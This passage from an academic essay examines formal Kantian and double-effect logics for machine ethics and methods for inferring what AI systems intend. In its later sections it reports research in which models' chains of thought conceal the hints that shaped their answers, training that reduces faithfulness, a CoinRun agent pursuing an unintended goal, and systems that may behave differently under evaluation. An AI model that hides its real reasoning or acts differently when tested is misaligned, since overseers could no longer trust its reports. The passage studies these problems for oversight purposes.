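Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. None of the premises describes anything as wrong, which is the main attraction of the approach.

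### A contradiction without the universal law

B3 is far too strong. With it, we can derive a contradiction from Karli's maxim alone:

1. Suppose Karli acts on her maxim. By R5, she makes Jan a false promise.
2. By R6, the promise causes her to have travel money.
3. By B2, Jan believes it.
4. By B3, nobody makes false promises, which contradicts step 1.

Since the maxim implies a contradiction, R3 and R2 produce one as soon as Karli wills it. The proof includes nothing about what everybody else does, so it doesn't apply Kant's test. On Kleingeld's reading, a maxim passes that test only if one can will it as one's own and, at the same time, as a universal law. Olson's rule has the same form, but here willing the maxim as one's own is enough to produce the contradiction.

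With B3, the logic also forbids honest borrowing whenever the premises include even one false promise. Nobody then believes any promise to repay, so no promise can get anyone travel money, and an honest borrower's maxim contradicts R6.

Korsgaard points out that real practices survive occasional violations and collapse only under universal ones. A better premise would be that people believe promises to repay only if at least one person who wants travel money makes no false promises. Karli's maxim is then consistent by itself, because somebody else can be honest. The contradiction arises, as it should, only when the maxim is combined with the universal law, under which everyone who wants the money makes false promises.

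Olson's proof about murdering a rival for a job doesn't have this problem. Its premise is that murder gets someone a secure job only if nobody murders the murderer, and the maxim itself doesn't imply that anybody will.

### Willing every consequence

R3 makes the will closed under implication. If the premises state that a filling will hurt, the dental patient who wills the filling also wills the pain, so R3 has the same side-effect problem.

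The rule has stranger results because "φ implies ψ" is true whenever ψ is true. Anyone who wills anything therefore wills every fact in the premises. By R2, nobody can will something the premises show to be false.

This undermines the test, because most universal laws are false. Suppose Karli takes a Saturday job to get travel money. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money takes a Saturday job. If the premises state that Jan wants travel money and has no Saturday job, the law is false. Karli can't will it without also willing its opposite, so the logic forbids her to take the job. More generally, it forbids any maxim if the premises mention someone who shares the purpose and doesn't do the act.

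The usual remedy is to apply such a rule only to what follows from logic alone. This would block the false-promise proof, which also applies R3 to facts about Karli's world, such as that somebody else wants travel money. A builder would have to separate the premises that stay true in the imagined world, such as premises about how trust works, from those that the universal law may change, such as premises about what people do.

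Kant may not need anything as strong as R3. In the passage Korsgaard relies on, he holds that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power. This covers going to the dentist but not the pain. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof need a stronger principle, because disbelief in promises is an effect of the universal law and not a means to anything. Kleingeld suggests an intermediate principle, that willing something entails willing what one knows to be its necessary and immediate implications. She leaves open whether willing something entails willing everything that logically follows from it.

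### The surgeon and the murderer

Olson illustrates the importance of purpose with two cases in which Karli makes the same cut. In the first, Karli cuts Jan with a knife to murder her and get the job. In the second, Karli is a surgeon who cuts Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. A rule against harm would forbid both cuts unless it had an exception for surgery. Olson states that the logic would permit the surgeon's maxim, because cutting a willing patient would still save her life if everybody did it.

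Olson doesn't prove this result, and the cases differ in more than purpose. Jan consents to only one of the cuts, and only one kills her. A program that doesn't represent purpose could use either fact to distinguish the cases.

The surgeon's maxim may not even pass the universalisation test. Under Olson's method, it becomes the law that everyone who wills that somebody's life be saved cuts that person. Jan's husband wills that her life be saved, so he cuts her too. If the premises include that surgery works only when no untrained person joins in, the surgeon's cut no longer saves Jan, and her maxim is impermissible. The natural solution is to add circumstances to the maxim, such as "when I am a surgeon and the patient has agreed", but Olson leaves these out because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

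The logic also can't represent failed attempts, because R5, R6 and R1 together imply that anyone who acts for a purpose achieves it. It can't describe a surgeon who operates to save a patient who then dies, or a would-be murderer whose victim survives. Purpose is most useful to a reasoner in these cases, because the outcome doesn't reveal it.

Korsgaard concedes that the practical reading has trouble with killing for revenge or out of hatred. Someone who kills to get a job needs to stay alive to enjoy it, but someone who kills out of hatred only wants the victim dead. Universal killing wouldn't prevent that, so this killer passes the test. In Olson's logic, the verdict would depend on whether the killer has enemies. If the premises include that somebody wants the killer dead, she is murdered under the universal law, and R4 produces a contradiction because only the living can will anything.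 Without that premise, the logic permits the killing.

### Helping others for leisure time

Olson's third example is the maxim of never helping anybody, in order to have leisure time. The premises are that everyone wills leisure time and that nobody can live without some help. Under the universal law nobody helps anyone, so Karli wills that she isn't alive. But by R4, willing her maxim requires her to be alive, so the maxim is impermissible.

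The argument so far is close to Kant's. But Olson then derives a duty, using the definition that doing φ for the purpose ψ is obligatory when omitting φ for that same purpose is impermissible. It follows that Karli ought to help somebody *in order to have leisure time*.

Helping people usually takes up leisure time. If the premises include that helping won't give Karli any leisure time, then the maxim of helping for the sake of leisure contradicts R6 and is impermissible. The same maxim is then both obligatory and impermissible in the logic. The false promise example has a similarly odd result: Karli ought to adopt the maxim of refraining from lying to Jan for the purpose of getting travel money.

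If it is wrong for Karli to refuse to help anyone for the sake of leisure, she ought to give up that policy. It is a mistake to infer that she ought to help people for the sake of leisure, which reverses the act but keeps the purpose. What her purpose in helping should be is a separate question, and "because they need it" is a better answer than leisure.

### Searching for a contradiction that may not exist

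A program can establish that a maxim is impermissible by finding a contradiction. If the maxim is permissible, there is no contradiction to find, and because Olson's logic contains first-order logic, the search may never end, as with the calculus for double effect.

Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if the logic can't prove it permissible. This doesn't help, because the logic counts a maxim as provably permissible exactly when no contradiction follows. A builder could make the robot treat a maxim as prohibited whenever the analysis runs out of time, but the robot would then refuse some innocent acts because they were hard to analyse. A better option would be to give the program a fixed list of agents and actions, so that "everyone" becomes a finite list of names, which removes this source of undecidability.

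The verdict also depends on how much background knowledge the program has. With no premises, murdering the rival is permissible, because nothing connects being murdered with losing the job. A program that lacks relevant facts will therefore permit too much. Adding a fact can also make a permitted action impermissible, so a verdict may need revising whenever the robot learns something, a possibility that *Deontological Machine Ethics* also mentions.

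Olson concedes several limits. The account of causation is only a working definition, and the list of what willing requires is incomplete. The logic's quantifiers, "everyone" and "someone", can't express that promising survives a few lies, which would take quantifiers like "few" and "most". The most serious limit is that the logic takes maxims as given. If somebody describes the murder as destroying a collection of cells, the maxim may pass. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, so the logic may reduce the need for human intuition without removing it.

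### Acts as conclusions from reasons

Singh includes circumstances in maxims, which raises the tailoring problem that Olson wanted to avoid. A man could adopt the maxim "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get money". Few people have that name, so trust would survive if they all lied to get money, and the maxim passes.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, hold that behaviour is an action only if it can be explained by the agent's reasons as well as by physical causes. An action therefore has the form of a conditional, "if these reasons apply, do this", which they call an *action plan*. The agent must regard each reason as necessary and all of them together as sufficient.

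One of their examples is a shopper who steals a watch for two reasons: he would like a new one, and he can get away with stealing it. Writing C for the reasons, A for the act and *a* for the agent, the plan passes only if

◇P(C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(C(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The shopper must be able to rationally believe that he could have his reasons and steal the watch in a world where everyone with the same reasons steals one. He can't rationally believe this, because the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it.

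To prevent tailoring, an action plan must be as general as the agent's reasoning allows. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. A plan limited to such meetings passes because they happen so rarely. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, the boss isn't part of his reason. His real plan is to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time and he can get away with it. That plan fails because the city would crack down if every driver followed it. Likewise, John Doe's name isn't one of his reasons if he would tell the same lie under another name. The rule also allows the hospital robot's plan to pass, since its reason for recharging at three is that the charger is free.

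An engineer can partly automate this check for a planner by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether the planner still chooses the act. When the agent is a person, someone has to judge what that person's reasons are.

In this approach, the purpose is one of the reasons, and the test is whether the reasons would still apply. The verdict therefore depends on how cautious the wrongdoer is. A thief who doesn't care whether he gets caught has only one reason, which is that he wants a watch. He would still have that reason after the shop installed locks, and he might still be able to smash the glass, so his plan may pass.

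Hooker and Kim add a principle of autonomy that could stop some of these acts. An action plan is wrong if the agent has to believe that it interferes with other people's ethical action plans. In their example, someone plans to cross the road if no cars are coming. Dragging her back when the road is clear interferes with her plan, but dragging her back from a car she hasn't noticed doesn't, because her plan didn't include crossing in front of one. To apply the principle, a system needs a record of the conditions in other people's plans as well as what they are doing.

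Hooker and Kim treat the programmer, not the machine, as the agent in the full sense, and they apply the test to the rules the programmer puts into the machine. Programmers also have to find the most general plans and decide what it is rational to believe, which Hooker and Kim regard as matters of fact that require no moral intuition. That seems right about whether a shop would install locks, but it is less clear about which of several descriptions gives somebody's real reason.

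Hooker (2018) goes further in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, concluding that all actions are ethical. If a plan fails the test, Hooker argues, the reasons behind it are incoherent and can't explain the behaviour, so the behaviour wasn't an action. This is awkward for an ethical reasoning system, which would have to report that the watch thief did nothing wrong because taking the watch wasn't an action. His two reasons also explain why he took it, and they fail only when we imagine everybody acting on them.

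### Treating people as ends

Korsgaard thinks Kant's second formula deals easily with killing out of hatred. It forbids treating people merely as means and requires treating them as ends at the same time. Lindner and Bentzen formalise it by adding two things to the causal models used in HERA: a list of the people involved, and a list of which acts and consequences affect each person for better or worse. Their definitions are:

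- An act treats someone as an **end** if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.
- On **Reading 1**, it treats someone as a **means** if something that affects them helps to cause a goal of the act.
- On **Reading 2**, it treats someone as a **means** if the act or any of its direct consequences affects them.

An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. The hateful killing is impermissible on both readings, because the attack affects the victim and its goal is the victim's death. The surgeon's operation is permissible, because her goal benefits the patient she cuts. The model can also represent a surgeon who wants her patient dead but whose operation saves him. Reading 2 forbids her act, but Reading 1 permits it because the death she wanted never happened, so nothing caused it.

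The readings also differ on the trolley switch. The person on the side track plays no part in saving the five, so Reading 1 permits diverting the trolley. Reading 2 forbids it because doing so affects him and no goal benefits him.

Both readings are demanding in everyday life. If Bob gives Alice flowers only so that Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight, his act is impermissible even though everyone benefits. It becomes permissible if Alice's happiness is also one of his goals. A taxi passenger must likewise include the driver's earnings among the goals of the trip.

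Failing to help is harder to capture. In their example, Alice is drowning and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. The equation is that Alice drowns if there was an accident and Bob doesn't rescue her, and both readings permit him to refrain. But since Bob must do one or the other, a modeller could equally write that Alice drowns if there was an accident and Bob *refrains*. Refraining then causes her death and Reading 2 forbids it, even though the two equations are equivalent and should give the same verdict.

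Lindner and Bentzen deal with rescue by adding a principle that an agent must choose, among the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob therefore has to save Alice. But under this principle only the number of people matters, not how much each one gains, so if Bob could instead make tea for two friends, he would have to make the tea. Lindner and Bentzen also accept that their definitions don't cover Kant's duty to develop one's talents, since a lazy life and an artistic one both have goals that benefit Bob.

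The definition of treating someone as an end is easy to satisfy. Suppose Karli borrows money from Jan on a false promise to repay it, and her goals are to travel and to send Jan a postcard. The postcard benefits Jan, and neither goal harms her, because the loss of the money is a consequence of the loan and not one of Karli's goals. Jan is therefore treated as an end, and both readings permit the false promise. To forbid it, the program would have to compare what Jan gains from Karli's goals with what she loses by the loan, or check whether Jan could agree to the exchange if she knew about it.

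## Establishing what a learned system intends

Most of these formalisms take as a premise some statement of the agent's purpose, such as a maxim, a goal or a list of intended consequences. An engineer can look up this statement in a BDI agent's stored intentions. A neural network stores only numbers adjusted during training, often billions of them, and none is labelled as an intention.

### The gray box requirement

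Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set a minimum standard between black boxes, whose compliance with double effect nobody can verify, and white boxes, whose intentions and beliefs an inspector can establish at any moment. Under this *gray box requirement*, an inspector must always be able to establish:

1. what the system intends and doesn't intend;
2. which acts are prohibited for it.

(The printed formula for the second item, ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬φ), means that φ is *not* prohibited.) Prohibitions are easier to establish than intentions, because somebody outside the system can write them down, whereas intentions are facts about the system itself.

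Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch how two kinds of system could meet the requirement. With a classical planner, the intention is the explicit goal it takes as input. If an effect is a precondition of one action in the plan, they count it as a means to whatever later actions produce. This rule needs more work. Suppose a hospital robot unplugs a ventilator to free the socket, plugs itself in and charges, then delivers a letter. The ventilator being unplugged is a precondition of plugging in, so it counts as a means to delivering the letter, even if the robot already had enough charge to deliver it. But it doesn't count as a means to charging, because the action that needs the free socket also starts the charging, and the rule covers only what later actions produce.

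Their other example is an agent that maximises reward without seeing the full state of the world. They suggest dividing each state into variables, so that a program can tell good effects from bad ones, and specifying goal states for the agent to reach. This supplies a true premise only if the trained agent pursues the specified goal, which is in doubt.

### Asking the system

A black box that reports its intentions in words may be dishonest. Even an honest report can be false, because the system may lack accurate information about what drives its behaviour.

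Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. In a common test, experimenters add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, mentions the hint. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20% of cases. In 2026, Young tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and got faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

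The failures to acknowledge hints are systematic. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the model DeepSeek-R1. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Anyone who tested it only with harmful hints would have trusted its explanations far too much.

Training may explain some of this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training scores a chain of thought by the answer it leads to, and a model can reach the right answer without following the reasoning it writes down. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a consistent 2026 result, in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held up. The same objection applies to natural language autoencoders, which put a network's internal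 activity into words. Their training rewards words that allow the activity to be reconstructed accurately, and words could do that without describing it correctly. So looking inside the network doesn't automatically turn it into a gray box.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain a decision can change the decision. It also warns against drawing conclusions from a single run, because the same model may give a different explanation next time.

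Researchers still disagree about how bad the problem is. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) has a sceptical title, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems possible, since an explanation can leave out one cause and still be right about the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test measures a proxy, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

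*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) holds that models' explanations of themselves help people predict the models' behavior. This is useful, but an explanation can predict behavior correctly without giving the real reason for it. Suppose the dog-hating car explains every swerve by saying that it wanted to spare the human. The explanation correctly predicts what the car does whenever it has to hit either a human or a dog. It fails only when there is a dog in the road and no human, and an inspector might never test that case.

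### Guaranteeing the outcome

An inspector can change a system's situation and watch what it does instead of asking what it intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a behavioural version of its definition of intention that doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities or beliefs. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change how it acts. As in the original definition, an outcome also counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that must all be guaranteed before the agent's behaviour changes.

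Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice in every altered situation and departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. Few real systems choose that well. The definition also covers very simple systems. A thermostat "intends" the room to be warm because it leaves the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition suits a system better the more it behaves like a rational agent.

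Their main example with a reinforcement-learning agent reuses earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end. By the behavioural definition, it didn't intend to get the coin, although the designers had wanted it to. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, didn't go to the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by the same definition it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues couldn't check every set of outcomes, so the first result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own for running to the end.

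They also tried the test on GPT-4, which has long since been superseded. They changed the user's message so that an outcome seemed guaranteed, and compared the replies:

| Original situation | Outcome guaranteed | Change in GPT-4's reply | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | From "seek emergency help" to "yes, chew aspirin" | It intended the user to get help |
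| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting | It intended this |
| The same | The user says "apple" | It goes on hinting at bananas | It didn't intend this |
| A user wants French instructions for making the explosive C-4 put into English | The user already knows how to make C-4 | From translating to refusing | It intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

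These demonstrations use one dialogue for each condition, so they give no success rates. A model that picks its words partly at random can also change its reply by chance. A proper test would run each version many times and compare how often each kind of reply occurred.

The last verdict is the most doubtful. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. If so, it didn't intend to teach anyone to make C-4. Or it may have recognised them all along and given more weight to harmlessness once the user said "C-4", in which case it may have intended to. To help separate these explanations from a real effect of the guarantee, a control could have the user say "these are instructions for C-4" without claiming to know them already. If GPT-4 still refused, then naming the explosive was enough to cause the refusal.

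The test has a deeper weakness with language models, because a sentence in a prompt doesn't guarantee that what it says is true. A model that doubts the ambulance is coming has no reason to change its advice. One that recognises the sentence as a test could change its reply to suggest a different purpose.

### Measuring how close an agent comes to causing a crash

After an accident, nobody can guarantee the outcome and run the event again. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, work from the agent's policy and a Markov decision process that describes its surroundings. For each state, a model checker calculates three probabilities of reaching the event: *P* under the agent's own policy, *P*max under the policy most likely to reach it, and *P*min under the policy least likely to. Two measures follow:

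- **Scope of agency** = *P*max − *P*min. This is how much difference the agent could have made.
- **Intention quotient** = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min). This is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to reach the event and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it.

For a sequence of states, the method takes the average scope of agency and a weighted average of the quotient, with more weight on states where the agent had more influence. If the average scope is at least 0.5, an average quotient of at least 0.75 is evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 is evidence against it.

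In their example, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. The model has about 120,000 states. It compares the car only with policies that don't stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moved would be very safe but useless. Along the path to the crash, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency only 0.18, so the program couldn't reach a verdict. It then generated variations, for instance with a less slippery road or without the truck, and added them to the analysis until the averages gave an answer. For three different driving policies, the results were:

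| Policy | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (the original car) | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100, the limit | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

In the actual crash, the first car had little influence over whether it hit anyone. The evidence comes mostly from the extra scenarios, which show what it would have done on other roads. The verdict is therefore more about how the car drives in general than about its purpose on that day.

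The quotient also can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. A bystander who throws the trolley switch makes the death of the person on the side track certain, when it would otherwise have been impossible. Both measures equal 1, so the program reports evidence that she intended the death. A car that drives fast because it is late may score high for the same reason. False beliefs can cause the opposite error. A car that aims at a pedestrian may miss almost every time, and so get a low quotient, if its sensor puts him three metres from where he is.

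Cano Córdoba and colleagues recognise that a policy doesn't reveal an agent's beliefs, and claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes using the method to help determine responsibility after an accident.

### Detecting an agent from the data

Compagno and Zennaro start from data about a system and first ask whether an agent has been acting on it. In one example, the weather and the heater both affect the temperature of a room, but neither affects the other. The data shows that the heater is on whenever the weather is bad, and only then, and that the room is always warm. The causal model can't explain why the heater follows the weather. An agent who checks how warm the room would be without heating, and sets the heater accordingly, would explain it.

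Once investigators know that there is an agent, they can use experiments to find out which result of its action it responds to. With smoking, they could vary the pleasure and the tar separately and see which one changes how much people smoke. The same approach could in principle show which result a language model intends when it uses a tool.

The inference from the heater data holds only if the causal model is complete. If the heating company switches heaters on according to the weather forecast, the same pattern appears even though nobody in the house has done anything. The method would also count a thermostat as an agent. It can miss real agents too. Compagno and Zennaro note that an agent's interventions don't always leave an unexpected dependence in the data. They prove their results only for very simple causal structures, and they assume that the agent acts before the background conditions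 change. Someone who takes six hours to get the heater going may be responding to weather that has already passed.

### Measuring degrees of intention

Two other proposals measure how intentional a system's behaviour is as a whole. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, take five features from neuroscience and define each using information theory:

- **Conflict.** The current events leave it uncertain what the agent will do next.
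- **Control.** The agent acts as it does despite events that made this action less likely. A commuter who walks past a $20 bill is an example.
- **Memory.** Its past actions help to predict its next one.
- **Endogeny.** No single event tells an observer much about its next action.
- **Complexity.** Several events taken together do predict the next action, though none of them does so alone.

An agent needs all five features, since an agent that chose by throwing a die would score high for conflict. Pandžić and colleagues expect a reinforcement-learning agent that plans with a model of its surroundings to score higher on most measures than one that doesn't, and a reflex agent to score low. They haven't yet tested these predictions.

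Having more of one feature can mean having less of another. A distraction that makes the chosen action less likely carries information about that action, so control lowers endogeny unless distractions are rare or weak. A reliable agent's behaviour may also look like a reflex. If the hospital robot fetches blood whenever a ward requests it, the request alone predicts what the robot will do, so it scores low for conflict and endogeny even though it has a stored intention that anyone can read.

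Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test for regulators and developers. Human raters would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence. The average would place the system in one of five levels, with more oversight at higher levels. A hypothetical program that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest level, so a lawyer might have to approve its key clauses. Chiappetta and Mahari emphasise that designers can lower a system's score by limiting its memory, planning or freedom to act.

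A system that scores 4 on everything is in the highest level. If its designers cut its foresight to 0, its average score falls to 3.2 and it drops a level, even though a persistent system that can't anticipate harm may need more supervision. Regulators should therefore look at the separate scores, which Chiappetta and Mahari also use to suggest particular constraints. They describe the test as unvalidated and warn that systems might behave differently under evaluation.

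Neither proposal identifies *what* a system intends. A high score for the second self-driving car wouldn't show whether it intended to spare the human or to kill the dog, so neither proposal can supply the premise that double effect requires.

| Method | What it reports | What an inspector needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural test | Whether the system intends a given outcome | A way to guarantee outcomes and run the system again |
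| Intention quotient | How close the agent came to making an event as likely as possible | A probabilistic model of the surroundings, and the agent's action in each relevant state |
| Intentional interventions | Whether an agent acted, and which result it responded to | The correct causal structure, data and usually experiments |
| Information measures | How far behaviour has the structure of intentional action | A long record of events and actions, with stable probabilities |
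| Functional Intentionality Test | An overall level for oversight | Tasks designed for the field, and raters who agree |

### Whether language models have intentions at all

If language models can't have intentions, none of these methods can reveal any. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such models aren't morally responsible for what they produce, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself. Commitment in turn requires mental states that mean something to the agent and the capacity to regard actions as its own. Keshet thinks a language model's output is like a thermometer reading. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake as a person would.

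The title refers to how these models generate text. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and a procedure picks one, often at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet argues that this isn't choice, because nothing in the model endorses one answer over another. In Keshet's view, reasoning models that generate several solutions and keep the most common one don't endorse it either.

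Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make something an agent. But describing how a system picks tokens doesn't show that no goal influences the probabilities, any more than describing neurons shows that people have no goals. Keshet also states that training teaches a model to predict human text and involves no sampling. For many current models, this is true only of the first stage of training. They are then trained with reinforcement learning, in which they generate their own answers and are adjusted according to how well those answers score. This is much closer to how the CoinRun agents acquired their goals.

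Functional accounts require less. For Chiappetta and Mahari, a system is intentional to the extent that it behaves in certain organised ways, whether or not it is conscious. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition of intention approximately applies to GPT-4 because it adapts robustly enough to changes in its prompt. On interpretive accounts, which follow Dennett's intentional stance, intention depends partly on how observers describe a system. Pandžić and colleagues explain that McGregor and others have formalised this idea by treating a description in terms of beliefs and goals as justified when it gives accurate and compact predictions. On that view, two observers who had to predict different things could reasonably describe the same model differently.

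An ethical reasoner needs to know whether a goal steers a language model's behaviour, and which goal. It doesn't need to settle whether anything means something to the model. In the banana game, GPT-4 behaved as though a goal steered it. Keshet could accept this and still deny that GPT-4 had committed itself to anything or deserved blame, because the argument's conclusion is about responsibility.

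### Risky agents without intentions

Courts can't wait for this dispute to end, since liability for defamation, copyright infringement and many crimes can depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that current AI programs have no intentions in the way humans do, and worry that companies could escape liability by using them. Their solution is to apply objective standards, as the law already does in other areas. It has two parts:

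1. Where the law needs an intention, it should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
2. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design and use a program should be liable if they failed to take reasonable care.

If the law already sets a stricter standard for humans, the same standard should apply to programs. A company that manages clients' money as a fiduciary, for example, would still owe them the highest level of care when it uses AI to do so.

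Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect their freedom. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Without this rule, people might be afraid to say true and valuable things. A program has no political liberty to protect and isn't afraid of being sued.

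If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to test it, filter its output and warn users. The user does have intentions, and if he wrote the prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, the law should treat him as having acted with malice.

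Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead propose a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and apply them to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies of their own. Like Ayres and Balkin, they don't think the law has to make AI systems legal persons. Their approach makes evidence about a system's goals relevant in court, so applying it would also raise the problems of collecting that evidence.

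The presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose avoids those problems, but an ethical reasoner can't use it to apply double effect. If a program diverts a runaway trolley, the death on the side track is a foreseeable consequence, so under the legal presumption the program intended it. The act would then fail the doctrine's clause against intending bad effects, even though this case is the doctrine's standard example of a permissible act. A system that has to apply both the legal presumption and double effect would need to store the presumed intention separately from the inferred one.
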